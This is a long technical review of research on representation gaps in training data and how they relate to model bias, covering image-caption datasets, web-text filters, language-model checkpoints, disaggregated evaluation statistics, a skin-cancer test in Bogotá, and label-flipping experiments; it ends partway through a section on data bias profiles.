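The gender classifier labelled 97.2% of held-out test images correctly, and the ethnicity classifier 87.4%. These scores overstate accuracy because the test images came from the same pool of cases on which the labelling models had agreed. A better check used 648 images that two people labelled independently. For ethnicity, Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.638 between people and the classifier and 0.654 between the two people.

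So the classifier did almost as well as a second human would have. But that is a weak standard, because the two people agreed only moderately. The labels are also still observers' judgments, which are more trustworthy for totals than for any one person.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. The classifier labelled ethnicity "unclear" in more than half of the boxes. It labelled about 28% of all boxes White, roughly four times as many as Black, the next largest group. White people therefore made up more than half of those who received an ethnic label. Whether they are also a majority of everyone pictured depends on who is in the "unclear" boxes, and the classifier used that label more readily than the human checkers did.

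Girrbach and colleagues also searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, then compared each group's share of the matching images with its usual share:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{share of images with crime words}}{\text{usual share of images}} - 1$$

If a group made up 4% of the people in the collection and 12% of those pictured with crime words, $\Delta$ would be +200%.

| Perceived group | Change in share with crime words |
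|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People whom the classifier labelled Middle Eastern appeared with crime words about three times as often as expected, and 40% of their captions with any emotional tone were negative, the highest share of any ethnic group. They were also one of the smallest groups in the collection. A developer who saw only the head count might add more pictures of Middle Eastern people from the same sources, which would probably add more captions like these.

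Searching the captions for a word does not show a person's role in the story. A caption containing "murder" may accompany a photograph of a victim, a detective or an actor. The role matters for judging the captions, but perhaps less for its effect on the model, which learns from the pairing of word and picture in every case.

### From dataset bias to model bias

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether the gender imbalances in the data matched those in models, using words for people such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the images whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only women or only men, and used the share that showed women as their measure of dataset bias. They dropped words that appeared fewer than 100 times, which left 2,261 from their main list.

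CLIP is a type of model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, and gives an image and a caption similar numbers if they belong together. For each word $c$, the researchers measured how much closer it was to pictures of women than to pictures of men:

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean similarity to women} - \text{mean similarity to men}}{\text{standard deviation of similarity over all the pictures}}$$

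Stable Diffusion generates images from text, so the researchers could measure its bias more directly. They asked two versions for pictures of each kind of person, kept those that showed exactly one person whose gender was clear, and calculated the share of women.

A straight line relating each word's bias in the dataset to its bias in the model explained 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation in a CLIP model's bias, depending on the set of pictures used to test it. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, it explained 64% and 63%. Such a close fit is to be expected, because CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions. If most pictures captioned "nurse" show women, placing the word nearer to pictures of women lowers the model's error.

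These percentages describe how well the data predict which words lean towards women and which towards men. They do not mean that the data caused 60 to 70% of the bias. Suppose that women appear in 30%, 50% and 70% of the training pictures for three jobs, and in 10%, 50% and 90% of the pictures a model generates. A straight line through these points explains 100% of the variation, even though the model has doubled the imbalance.

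Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain any model on changed data, so the result is a correlation. Other web collections probably have similar stereotypes, and a model trained on one of them might fit the LAION-400M figures nearly as well. The Stable Diffusion models themselves learned from subsets of a different, larger collection, LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to be similar. A smaller concern is that one of the three models that labelled people for the gender classifier also judged the gender of the people in the generated pictures, so any consistent errors it makes could affect both sides of the comparison.

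Some of the unexplained variation may come from indirect links, where a word becomes associated with a gender through other words that often appear beside it. Using curves instead of straight lines improved the fit by only one to three percentage points.

The same test for ethnicity was inconclusive because too few images paired these words with people who were not White to give reliable shares. This method is therefore least informative about the effect of a representation gap for the groups with the largest gaps. Girrbach and colleagues suggest experiments with rebalanced data instead.

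### What filtering removes

Developers of language models usually run web text through automatic filters before training, to keep pages in the languages they want and drop pages that look badly written, obscene or hateful. A reviewer has to compare the text before and after filtering to see which groups the filters removed, because counting groups in the finished dataset does not show this.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It selected sites with an "about" page, from which software could extract the owner's interests, occupation and country. It then ran another page from each site through ten filters rebuilt from published descriptions.

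One test removed the 10% of pages that a filter scored lowest. If the scores were unrelated to occupation, the filter would have removed about 10% of each occupation's pages. A filter that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. Developers call this a quality filter, but its scores depend heavily on a page's topic.

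Filters meant to find English text disproportionately removed pages linked to Asia. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained many local names that the software misclassified as foreign words. The filters also favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors.

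They did not study race or gender, since few people state them on such pages. They tested each filter alone, although developers use several in a row. They also note that removal isn't always harmful, as some writers would rather not have their work in a training set.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that a filter like the one used for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, favoured writing from richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Lucy and colleagues report that *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that image filters excluded LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

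Many developers now filter web pages with classifiers that score how educational each page is. According to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough for it to pass the filter. A filter that responds to style will tend to penalise people who write in other styles.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans use, in 12 public training collections. A dialect classifier found it in 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered collection and in 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only "educational" pages. Of the 16 filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove this variety than the English associated with White Americans.

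The percentages are rough. Three native speakers checked a sample and found features of the dialect in only 44.7% of the texts that the classifier had rated 50 to 60% likely to contain it, and in just 23.0% of those it had rated at least 90% likely. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The checkers also thought that 51% of the texts in the filtered version of C4 that did have features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these were company marketing. A higher count could therefore mean more imitation of the dialect rather than better representation.

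In the newest audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, and 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans. The rates in ordinary web text are far lower. A list of slurs, however, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and two machine-learning filters flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of the sentences about Central Americans. Most of the disparity thus seems to come from one crude word list, which a developer could replace.

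Two students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this is not the error rate a developer should expect. Still, the result is a reason to have people read some of what a filter removes before deleting the rest.

### Tracing a language model's bias to its text

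Filtering audits show which text filters removed from a model's training data, but not whether including it would have changed the model's behavior. To find that out, researchers need a model whose developers have released both the training text and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou et al., 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints on pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so 50% means no overall preference.

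In a small version of OLMo 2, an open model, most of the bias appeared in about the first 7% of pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training to follow instructions and give answers people prefer changed the bias score little.

They also checked whether the bias followed the text. For a group's name $u$ and a description $v$, they calculated

$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

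which is 0 if the two words appear near each other as often as chance would predict, 1 if twice as often and 2 if four times as often. Subtracting the value for the opposite description shows how far the text leans towards the stereotype. From step 2,000 of training onwards, models tended to prefer the stereotype more strongly where the text leaned further towards it, even after allowing for how common the words were.

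Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers should tackle bias during pretraining, but they found no dependable way to do so by choosing data. They compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised the bias score by 3.70 percentage points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.85 for another. These differences may be partly noise, because the overall score varied by 3.94 points among ten models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Among the same ten models, the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points, which is just 14 of the 72 sentence pairs on that subject.

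The sentence test also has limits. It measures which sentence a model rates as more probable, and that difference may not appear in its answers to users. None of the models tested had more than 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

A correlation between text and bias doesn't show whether changing the text would help. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rewriting History*, using early checkpoints of OLMo 2. They picked professions for which the model was better at working out whom a pronoun referred to when the pronoun fitted the gender stereotype. In the next batch of training documents that mentioned those professions, they replaced the stereotypical pronouns with those of the other gender, then repeated that part of the training with everything else unchanged.

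The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank in both sizes of model tested, and for both male- and female-dominated professions. This is direct evidence that word pairings in the text cause some of the bias. Some of the gap remained, however, so word pairings were not the only cause. The experiment also changed only a short stretch of early training (500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger), so it does not show whether the improvement would last through the rest of training.

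### What an outsider can check when the data are secret

An outsider cannot repeat most of this work on a commercial model. Deas and colleagues could not examine the training data for GPT-4o or Llama 3, for example, because the developers had not released it. Repeating the pronoun experiment would also require the model's checkpoints and the exact order of the training documents.

Outsiders can still study the likely sources of training data. Common Crawl is public, and anyone can run a developer's filter on it if the developer has described the filter well enough to rebuild. Lucy and colleagues rebuilt and ran ten filters, but found other descriptions too vague. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the origins of pretraining data as "complex, layered, and opaque", so an audit of one public source may miss much of what a company added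 or removed later.

Reviewers can also test a model without seeing its training data. The Stable Diffusion test needs only prompts and pictures, so an outsider could run it on any public image generator. The sentence-pair test needs the probabilities that a model gives to whole sentences, which a company may not provide. If an image generator nearly always draws engineers as men, that is reason to suspect a similar imbalance in its training data, but not proof, because about a third of the variation between words remained unexplained even where researchers had the data.

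A developer who keeps the training text secret could still compare it before and after filtering and publish the share of pages removed for each region, topic and dialect. Outsiders could not verify those figures directly, but if they knew which filters the developer used, they could run the same filters on Common Crawl and see whether the results were similar.

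## Testing whether a gap in the data affects the model

Counting the cases from each group shows which groups a dataset lacks, but a developer also needs to know whether the model works worse for them. The usual first step is disaggregated evaluation, which measures the model's performance separately for each group, using labelled cases that the model did not see in training. Getting enough cases is difficult because developers often split one dataset into a training set and a test set, so a group that is scarce in the first is scarce in the second too.

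### How many test cases a group needs

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of a group's test cases. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 4% to 21%, and with 500, from about 8% to 13%. If the error rate for everyone else is 8%, the 50-case result is consistent with the group's rate being about half that or more than double it.

A test that ignores groups is worse still. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives the example of a system that should fail in no more than 5% of cases, but fails in 15% of cases for a group that makes up 1% of users and in 2% for everyone else. A random audit of 400 cases would include about four from the group and would pass the system 85% of the time. An audit of 1,600 cases would pass it almost every time, because a larger random sample only gives a more precise estimate of the overall failure rate, which is about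 2.1%.

If the system does work acceptably for the group, the auditor would need 31,200 random cases to have an 80% chance of showing it. Only about 312 of those would come from the group, so an auditor who can recruit its members directly needs about a hundredth as many people.

Many reviewers compare the gap between groups with a fixed limit, such as 20 percentage points. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that this treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They use a significance test that allows for group size, and they calculate how small a group can be before the test can no longer detect a disadvantage. If a system rejects 30% of all applicants, it must reject at least 6 people in a group of 10 before the difference is statistically significant. If it rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least 9. If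 it rejects 90%, the test can never find a significant disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if the system rejects all of them. For a very small group, a finding of no significant difference is therefore almost no evidence of equal treatment.

Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a reviewer who tests 40 groups should expect about two even if the model treats all the groups alike. Reporting the number of cases and the confidence interval beside each error rate helps with both problems. An alarm for a small group is a reason to collect more test cases before changing the model.

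### Why a good model can perform unequally

Even a large, reliable performance gap can have causes other than a gap in the data. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible model, trained on representative data, will generally perform differently across groups if the groups differ.

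Suppose 10% of people with clear medical scans are ill, and 30% of people with ambiguous scans are. A model that sees only the scan can do no better than call everyone healthy, which is wrong for 10% of clear scans and 30% of ambiguous ones. If 20% of group A's scans and 60% of group B's are ambiguous, the model's error rate is 14% for group A and 22% for group B. More scans from group B would not narrow this gap, though a better scanner might.

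To check for this, Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting everybody's test results so that the mix of scans matches group B's, then comparing the resulting error rate with group B's actual error rate. In the example both are 22%, so the mix of scans accounts for the whole difference.

The check would give the same result if the training data had contained too few ambiguous scans. The model would then read those scans poorly regardless of whom they came from, and the reweighting would again attribute the whole gap to the mix of scans. Pfohl and colleagues concede that their method cannot distinguish a badly trained model from a hard set of cases, so a reviewer cannot use it to rule out a representation gap.

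Another of their checks is to train the model with and without each person's group as an input. In their test on US census survey data, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of public health insurance coverage for nearly every group, with a smaller improvement in predictions of who earned more than $50,000. A clear improvement suggests that the other inputs relate to the outcome differently in different groups, in which case one group's records are a poor substitute for another's.

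Splitting the test results into subgroups cannot show how a model performs on people missing from the test data. Suppose members of one group go to hospital only when they are very ill. Training and test sets drawn from hospital records will then contain few of the group's mild cases. The model can do well on the test and still misjudge those cases in a clinic. The reviewer cannot detect this problem from the records alone and has to ask how patients came to be included.

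### The Colombian skin-cancer test

HAM10000 contains 10,015 images of skin lesions from Austria and Australia, and researchers often use it to train and compare classifiers. It does not record skin type, so they cannot break down its test results that way. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that about 5% of HAM10000's images show darker skin. They trained five classifiers on HAM10000 to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, then tested them on 165 images from Bogotá with known skin types.

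The most accurate classifier, ResNet50, correctly classified 83% of the HAM10000 test images. In Bogotá, it correctly classified 84% of the lesions on lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types I to III) and 66% of those on darker skin (types IV to VI). The following counts are calculated from the published rates.

| ResNet50 in Bogotá | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 107 | 58 |
| Malignant | 79 | 19 |
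| Malignant, and missed | 9 | 4 |
| Benign | 28 | 39 |
| Benign, but flagged | 8 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged share | 10% | 52% |

Morales-Forero and colleagues put most weight on precision, the share of flagged lesions that are cancers. The low precision for darker skin means that more of the flagged lesions are benign, but they take it to mean that the classifiers are more likely to mistake cancers for benign lesions.

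Much of this difference also comes from the base rates. About 74% of the lesions on lighter skin were malignant, compared with 33% of those on darker skin. If the base rate for darker skin had also been 74%, with the same true and false positive rates, about 16% of the flagged lesions on darker skin would have been benign, close to the 10% for lighter skin.

ResNet50 missed 21% of the malignant lesions on darker skin and 11% of those on lighter skin. This comparison is more worrying, but it rests on only 19 malignant lesions, and the difference is not statistically significant. The result is a good reason to run a larger test, but it is fairly weak evidence of how large the disparity is.

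The Bogotá test gives much stronger evidence that a model can fail in a new place. On the HAM10000 test images, the VGG16 classifier correctly cleared 56% of the benign lesions. In Bogotá it cleared 3 of the 28 on lighter skin and none of the 39 on darker skin. It flagged 159 of the 165 images, so it would be useless for screening anybody. The other four classifiers also cleared a smaller share of benign lesions in Bogotá than on HAM10000. Since lighter-skinned patients were affected too, skin type cannot be the whole explanation. The cameras, the mix of lesions or the way doctors chose the cases may also have differed.

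Testing on data from the place of use can therefore reveal a failure that the original test set does not. But to find out whether a shortage of images of darker skin in HAM10000 caused the errors, someone would have to change the training data and retrain the classifiers.

### Plotting performance against a group's share

Vethman and colleagues propose a practical way to do this. Their first plot shows how well a model works for each group as the group's share of the training data changes. To draw it, a developer takes these steps:

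1. Cut the larger group down until both groups have the same number of people with the disease and the same number without it.
2. Set a third of the people aside for testing.
3. Train a series of models on the rest, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in small steps. Keep the size of the training set and the proportion of ill people fixed.
4. Test every model on each group separately.

Fixing the size and the disease rate prevents either from producing a change that looks like an effect of representation. Cutting down the larger group wastes data, so Vethman and colleagues repeat the procedure 20 times with different samples.

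If a group's line slopes upwards as its share grows, representation affects the model. If the lines are flat but far apart, the model works better for one group, but the groups' shares of the data do not explain the difference at that sample size. If the lines are flat and overlap, there is no disparity on the chosen measure.

Vethman and colleagues tried this on Lifelines, a study of 167,729 people in the north of the Netherlands. The models used people's health records to predict who would develop cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes some years later. The measure was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to someone who goes on to develop the disease than to someone who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

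For cardiovascular disease, predictions for people over 50 improved until that group made up about half of the training data, then levelled off. Predictions for younger people did not get worse until the older group's share passed about 60%, so a training set with 50 to 60% older people worked well for both groups. When the mix of sexes or education levels changed, performance stayed level but differed between groups. For diabetes, the mix made little difference for any group, although the model was slightly better for younger people throughout.

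In practice developers usually add records instead of swapping them, so Vethman and colleagues also draw a three-dimensional plot of how well the model works for one group as the number of records from each group grows. The results depended on the type of model. With a method based on decision trees, records from one age group did little to improve predictions about the other. With logistic regression, a simpler method, adding younger people's records made predictions for older people worse. In that case, older people would be better off with their own model than with one trained on a larger pooled dataset.

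The plots need plenty of data from each group, so they can't be used where the shortfall is worst. Only 1.3% of the people in Lifelines were non-Western migrants, compared with 3.2% in the region and nearly 15% in the country. That was too few for Vethman and colleagues to test whether the shortfall affected the models.

### A formula for a group's error

The formula from Rolf and colleagues that the opening section introduced offers a way to reason about such curves:

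$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Suppose blood pressure rises with age at the same rate in two groups but starts from a different level in each. Records from either group help a model learn the rate, which reduces the $\tau$ term. Only a group's own records help the model learn that group's starting level, which reduces the $\sigma$ term. The exponents $p$ and $q$ set how quickly these terms shrink as examples are added. If $p$ is 0.5, a group needs four times as many examples to halve its $\sigma$ term.

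Take a training set of 10,000 examples, 5% of them from a small group that also makes up 5% of the population. Let $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ be 1, $p$ and $q$ be 0.5, and the floor $\delta$ be 0.05 for both groups. The small group has 500 examples, so its error is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{500}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} + 0.05 \approx 0.045 + 0.010 + 0.050 = 10.5\%$$

The large group has 9,500 examples and an error of 7.0%. With 5,000 examples each, both groups would have an error of 7.4%. Balancing would therefore remove the gap while raising the large group's error by only 0.4 percentage points.

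If the small group's floor rises to 0.10 and everything else stays the same, balanced data gives an error of 12.4% for the small group and still 7.4% for the large group, a gap of five points. The developer could equalise the errors only by making the model worse for the large group. This would mean cutting that group to about 280 of the 10,000 examples, which would give both groups an error of about 12%.

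### The share that minimises overall error

Under this formula, 5% of the training data is the wrong share for a group that makes up 5% of the population, even if the developer cares only about average accuracy.

In the original example, with 500 and 9,500 examples, one more example lowers the small group's error about 83 times as much as it would lower the large group's. The large group has 19 times as many people, so its errors count for 19 times as much in the average. Swapping one of its examples for one from the small group still brings a gain more than four times the loss. Further swaps pay until the two effects are equal, which happens when each group's share of the data is

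$$\alpha_g = \frac{(\gamma_g\, \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h\, \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

where $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the population and the sum runs over all groups. With $p = 0.5$, the exponent is two-thirds. The small group's term is $0.05^{2/3} \approx 0.136$ and the large group's is $0.95^{2/3} \approx 0.966$, so the small group should get $0.136 / 1.102$, or about 12.3% of the data.

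| Small group's share of the data | Small group's error | Large group's error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 7.20% |
| 12.3% | 8.8% | 7.1% | 7.16% |
| 50% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.41% |

The overall error barely changes between the top and bottom rows, while the small group's error falls by almost a third. Rolf and colleagues found a similar pattern in real datasets, where a wide range of mixes gave nearly the same overall error but quite different errors for each group. A developer can therefore often reduce a small group's error without raising the overall error much.

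The best mix does not depend on $\delta$, so a group's high error rate is not by itself a reason to collect more data from that group.

### How far to trust the formula

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and got very different results. One model classified pictures by whether they showed things that move by air or by land. Training on pictures of animals barely helped it classify vehicles, and vice versa. For predicting book ratings, course completion and income, the total amount of data mattered more.

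They also tested whether a small pilot sample could guide later data collection. They took 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, fitted the curves, and calculated which mix would give the lowest error for whichever genre had the higher error. On average, this mix beat both equal shares and population shares on that measure, without raising the overall error. But the recommendations varied widely between pilot samples. For a new training set eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten pilot samples.

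The formula also assumes that more data never makes a model worse. Rolf and colleagues found an exception in a collection of skin-lesion images that combined several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Leaving out that study's images raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, had even less success with the formula. In one fit, for women's chest X-rays, they estimated $\tau$ at about 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746, which is too uncertain to use. Small changes in the data or the fitting method gave quite different estimates. They attributed this to groups whose results did not improve as their share grew, which left no curve to fit. The formula is useful for working out what could be happening, but a developer should not order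 data based on its fitted values.

### When balancing makes no difference

Alloula and colleagues trained models on random samples from four datasets, then continued training them on 11 mixes for each attribute. The mixes ranged from 0% to 100% of one group in steps of ten percentage points, with the total amount of data held constant. They fitted a straight line to the model's accuracy on a group against that group's share of the data. The slope is the change in accuracy as the share goes from 0% to 100%.

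Slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, so some groups gained nothing from their own data and others gained up to 14 percentage points. The table shows some of these slopes in percentage points, averaged over the two groups in each comparison, for models in which every layer could change.

| Comparison | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 0.4 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Race | −0.3 | not tested | 3.7 |
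| Age | 0.9 | 4.9 | not tested |
| X-ray view | 3.4 | – | – |
| Source of the images | – | 12.9 | – |
| Sexual orientation | – | – | 9.4 |
| Random split | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 |

In the online comments, the model had to spot toxic ones, and the two groups were comments that mentioned the subject and comments that did not. The fourth dataset consisted of coloured handwritten digits.

The random splits show how much of a slope could be noise. By that measure, the sex of the patients made no real difference for chest X-rays but a clear one for skin lesions. A developer who finds that sex does not matter in one kind of medical image therefore still needs to test for it in others.

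The slopes were about twice as steep where a group's share was below 10% or above 90%. Going from no examples to a few therefore tends to help more than going from a fair number to an equal share. This fits the argument for guaranteeing every group a minimum count before trying to balance the groups.

Alloula and colleagues then tested three common explanations for why some groups benefit more than others. A group might benefit more if it was scarce in the original training data, if the original model did badly on it, or if its share of positive cases was unusually high or low. None of these explanations held consistently across the medical images and the comments.

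In the comments data, the original model's accuracy on a group and the group's proportion of toxic comments were both strongly correlated with the benefit. Accuracy was also moderately correlated with the benefit for chest X-rays. But scarcity, which is what a head count measures, had no statistically significant correlation with the benefit in any dataset. It came closest to significance in the comments data, where there were only 12 groups to compare. A representation gap is therefore a reason to test the model, but it is a poor predictor of the result.

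### Latent separation

Alloula and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call latent separation. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, and the network's last layer uses those numbers to give an answer. If the network gives sick men and sick women similar numbers, a last layer trained on men will also work for women, but if the numbers are far apart, the layer needs examples of both.

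In the handwritten digit example, the network had to classify each digit as odd or even. Red and green digits produced similar numbers, since colour is irrelevant to the task, and a network trained only on red digits did well on green ones. Digits below five and digits above five produced different numbers, and a network trained on one set did badly on the other. Both pairs of groups were equally common and equally easy for the original network, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the three usual explanations.

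Alloula and colleagues measure separation with total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two groups in the probability that their numbers fall in a given region. It is 0 if the groups' distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They always compare people with the same true label, such as sick men and sick women, so that a difference in base rates does not count as separation.

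They prove that if this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each label, then changing the mix of groups can alter a group's accuracy only by a limited amount:

$$|\text{change in group accuracy}| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{change in overall accuracy}|$$

For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.03 and a new mix changes overall accuracy by 0.2 points, no group's accuracy can change by more than 6.2 points. The proof assumes that the list of numbers stays fixed and that only the layer reading it changes.

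Low separation guarantees that the mix cannot matter much, but the mix may also matter little when separation is high. The limit can also be too loose to be useful. For the skin lesions, it exceeded 50 points in every comparison, partly because small samples inflate the distance. Even random halves of that dataset appeared to differ by more than 0.25.

Another problem with applying the theorem is that it concerns the distance between whole lists of numbers, whereas Alloula and colleagues estimate the distance for each number separately and take the average. Two groups can look alike on every number and still differ in how the numbers combine. The measured distance is therefore better for ranking attributes than as a guarantee.

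Separation ranked the groups well, in that those with greater separation tended to depend more on their share of the data. This was true both when the researchers retrained only the last layer and when they trained whole models from scratch. The effects were about ten times as large in the models trained from scratch, so a developer who adjusts only the last layer of somebody else's model has less to gain from rebalancing, whichever groups are involved.

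An experiment tested whether separation was a cause by training a chest X-ray model with a penalty for representing groups differently. Separation fell by about 13%, and the average slope fell from one percentage point to zero. But overall accuracy also dropped, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty is not a remedy. This is also only one experiment, on five comparisons in a single dataset.

The most practical test used two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained by other researchers on more than a million images. Alloula and colleagues first measured the separation between groups, then used it to predict which attributes would matter when balancing the data. Imaging attributes, such as the X-ray view and whether the scanner was portable, had the greatest separation, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. Balancing the data by view or type of scanner raised average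 group accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or ethnicity had little effect.

A developer with a limited budget can decide what data to collect by measuring separation, which does not require training dozens of models. Developers may also need to look beyond demographic labels. For example, if hospitals use portable scanners more often for one ethnic group, collecting more portable X-rays might help that group more than matching its share of the population in the dataset.

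### What a flat line does not excuse

Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse these results to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups. They recommend reporting the uncertainty, repeating the test in several ways and asking experts in the field whether the explanation makes sense. They also note that their groups were coarse, so even if the balance between white and non-white patients makes no difference, the balance among the many groups within "non-white" still might.

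The warning is justified, because a small test set, a broad category or a model that is equally bad for everyone can each produce a flat line. A developer who cites a flat line as a reason not to collect data should have to show it for the group in question, on the model people will use, with an interval narrow enough to exclude a harmful effect. If the group has too few records for this test, the developer has not shown that the gap is harmless.

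A disparity can still be unacceptable when changing the mix of groups in the training data does not change the model's performance. In the Lifelines data, the cardiovascular disease models worked better for one sex than for the other at every mix. Collecting more records from the worse-off sex would probably not have helped, but those people would still have received worse predictions. In such cases, the developer has to look for another cause, such as label bias, and for a remedy other than more data or reweighting.

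## Finding the cause of a disparity and choosing a correction

Developers need to find the cause of a disparity before choosing a correction, because more data does not fix every disparity. Experiments that deliberately degrade training data give some idea of how much harm each cause can do.

### Removing people and flipping labels

Ceccon and colleagues used seven datasets popular in fairness research. They split each into training, validation and test data, then damaged only the training and validation data. In some runs they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group. In others they kept everyone but changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative. A positive label usually meant a desirable outcome, such as a high income. They ran each experiment ten times and measured the equal opportunity gap. A gap of 0.08 means the share of real positives the model found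 was 8 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group than for the advantaged group.

| Prediction and grouping | Data unchanged | 80% of group removed | All of group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex (Adult) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Income, by marital status (Adult) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Reoffending, by ethnicity (COMPAS) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
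| Local crime rate, by ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Employment, by ethnicity (Folktables) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Credit risk, by age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

In the first row, which uses the Adult dataset of US census records, removing 80% of the women barely changed the gap. Removing all of them raised it to 0.21, and so did flipping 20% of their positive labels. Only about 11% of the women had a positive label, meaning they earned more than $50,000, so the flips changed about one in 44 of the women's records.

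A small number of label errors can matter because the model has to give a yes-or-no answer. Suppose 60% of women with a certain job and education have high incomes. A model that picks the likelier answer will classify all of them as high earners. Flipping a fifth of their positive labels lowers the recorded share to 48%, and the model will then classify none of them as high earners.

The experiments may understate the harm from representation gaps, because some groups were already scarce before the researchers removed anyone. For example, only 14% of the skin images showed very dark skin, so the "unchanged" data may already have had a gap. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that removing women mattered more for chest X-rays because women had made up nearly half of that dataset. Five of the seven datasets are also tables, and the results above for those five come from logistic regression, a simple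 method that can often apply what it learns from one group to another.

### How proxies carry label bias

None of these models had the person's group as an input, so they could reproduce a bias specifically against women only through proxies. Ceccon and colleagues measured how strong the proxies were by training a second model to predict the group. Its AUC (0.5 is random guessing) was 0.93 for sex in the Adult data and above 0.99 for sex in the chest X-rays. For ethnicity, it was only 0.69 in the COMPAS data and 0.68 in Folktables, a set of US census survey records.

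Flipped labels had little effect on the gap in those last two datasets, but the models could not easily distinguish whose labels were wrong, so they identified fewer real positives in both groups. The gap alone would not have revealed this loss, which is a good reason to report each group's true positive rate as well.

Removing proxies can limit the harm from biased labels. In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a shorter account of the work, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues removed the inputs most closely related to sex from the Adult data, one at a time. As they went from 13 inputs to 5, the second model's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.56, and flipped labels had less and less effect on the gap. But the removed inputs may also contain useful information about income, so a developer should check accuracy for each group after every removal.

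### The data bias profile

Ceccon and colleagues combine three measures into a "data bias profile". A developer can calculate all three from the dataset under review, without a cleaner dataset for comparison.

- Representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- Separation difference is a sign of possible label bias.
- Proxy strength is the AUC of a model that guesses the group from the other inputs.

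The first measure compares the groups with each other, so a 70:30 split scores 0.40 even if the reference population has the same split.

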